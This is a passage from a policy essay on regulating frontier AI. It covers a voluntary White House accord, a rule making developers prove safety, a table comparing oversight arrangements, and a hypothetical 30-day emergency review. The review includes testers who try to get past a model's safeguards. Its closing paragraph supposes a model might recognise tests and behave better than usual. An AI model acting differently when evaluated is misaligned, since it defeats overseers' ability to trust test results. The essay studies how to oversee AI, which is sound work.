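On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

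The accord has little in common with FINRA. A brokerage that breaks FINRA's rules faces fines or expulsion, and it can't quit FINRA and keep trading. A company that ignored the accord wouldn't break any law, though consumer protection officials might have a case if it had lied to customers about following it. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and only the companies can act on the findings.

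Existing industry cooperation has the same weakness. Lawfare notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The accord did bring in xAI, and outside auditors might find real problems. Trump also promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and five days later he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". If an auditor reports a serious failure and the company still releases its next model on schedule, that will show the public that the accord does little to restrain developers.

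### Making the developer prove safety

All of these arrangements can leave officials unsure. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in two of 20 attempts but can't tell whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. The model goes on sale if the law requires the agency to prove that it is dangerous, but its release is delayed if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

How sure the agency should be that a model is safe before allowing its release depends on how bad a wrongful release would be compared with a wrongful delay. If it would be 49 times as bad, the agency should allow release only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 50. If it would be only four times as bad, the agency could accept any chance below 1 in 5. Testers can estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, but legislators have to choose the ratio, because it expresses how much they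 mind one mistake compared with the other.

Putting the burden of proof on developers also improves regulators' access to evidence. A company that has to persuade an agency will look for good evidence and hand it over, whereas one that can sell its model without disclosing anything has little reason to. The company pays for the evidence, and taxes or industry fees fund the review. The FDA treats new drugs this way, and both the agency Amodei proposes and the later stage of Hassabis's plan would work in much the same way.

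The rule still depends on officials who can recognise weak evidence. Without them, a developer could win approval by sending a long document that nobody at the agency understood. The rule could also fail if officials refuse everything to avoid blame. An agency that approves every application, or none, probably isn't judging the evidence.

A burden of proof that applies only at release would also not cover models used only internally. A developer that expected a difficult review might keep its most capable model to itself for a year and use it to build the next one. Thomas's rule on internal models would prevent this, if the body knew the model existed.

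### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can say no | What it mainly supplies | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testers | Taxpayers | Nobody, unless a law adds the power | Skill | Reports come out late or lose detail |
| Disclosure and whistleblower laws | Developers | Nobody, though officials can fine | Access | Officials learn of incidents from the news |
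| Independent auditors | Usually the developer | Agencies or customers that require a good audit | Skill and access | Developers drop auditors after critical reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Donors, developers or the state | The developer, for now | Access | They never publish anything unwelcome |
| Licensed private regulators | Developers | The private regulator, or the state by removing its licence | Skill | Developers move to the most lenient one |
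| Supervised self-regulation | The industry | The industry's body, its supervisor and the courts | Skill and speed | The supervisor approves everything |
| White House accord | The companies | Each company, for itself | A promise | A bad audit changes nothing |
| Developer must prove safety | The developer, plus taxpayers or fees | The agency | Access and less room for bias | The agency approves everything or nothing |

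### A model due in 30 days

Imagine a legislature whose testing body has 50 technical staff, more than CAISI has but fewer than AISI has. A developer plans to release a new frontier model in 30 days. The legislature can pass a short emergency law this week but has no time to set up a self-regulatory body, license private regulators or accredit auditors.

A law could combine public testers, compulsory disclosure and a temporary burden of proof. It would require the developer to hand over the model it intends to sell, a version without safeguards, a list of every model it uses internally, and the results of every safety test it has run. A senior executive would sign the list. The company would face fines for omissions, and any employee who reported one would have legal protection.

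Thirty days contain about 20 working days, so the staff have 1,000 working days between them. They might divide up like this:

- 25 people test the model for help with hacking and biological weapons, and try to get past its safeguards.
- 10 read the developer's test records and look for results that its summary left out.
- 10 check how well the company protects the model from theft and how its own staff use it.
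- 5 turn the findings into a report that a minister can understand.

The testing body would need to borrow biologists and people with security clearance from other parts of the government. It could also pay an outside evaluator to help with the records, as long as the testing body chose the questions and received the answers first.

The law should also set a default in case the evidence is still unclear on the thirtieth day. A sensible one would let the developer offer the model only to vetted customers, with the model running on the developer's own computers. The developer would earn some revenue and could withdraw the model within hours if a problem appeared. Fixing the limit in advance would also restrain a biased developer without requiring officials to know as much as the developer does. The minister could lift the limit if the developer made a good case, and a judge could review it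 quickly. It would expire after 60 days unless the legislature renewed it.

This plan would catch large and obvious dangers much better than rare ones. If the testers make 3,000 realistic attempts to get dangerous help and the model refuses every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 100 of every 100,000 similar attempts after a full release would succeed.

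The legislature would still have to take several things on trust. The model might have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. The developer might change the model after the tests, although the testers could spot-check the version on sale. Nobody would know how well the safeguards would hold up against methods of attack not yet invented. If the developer had left a model off its list, the testers would be unlikely to discover it in a month, so the legislature would be relying on an employee to come forward.
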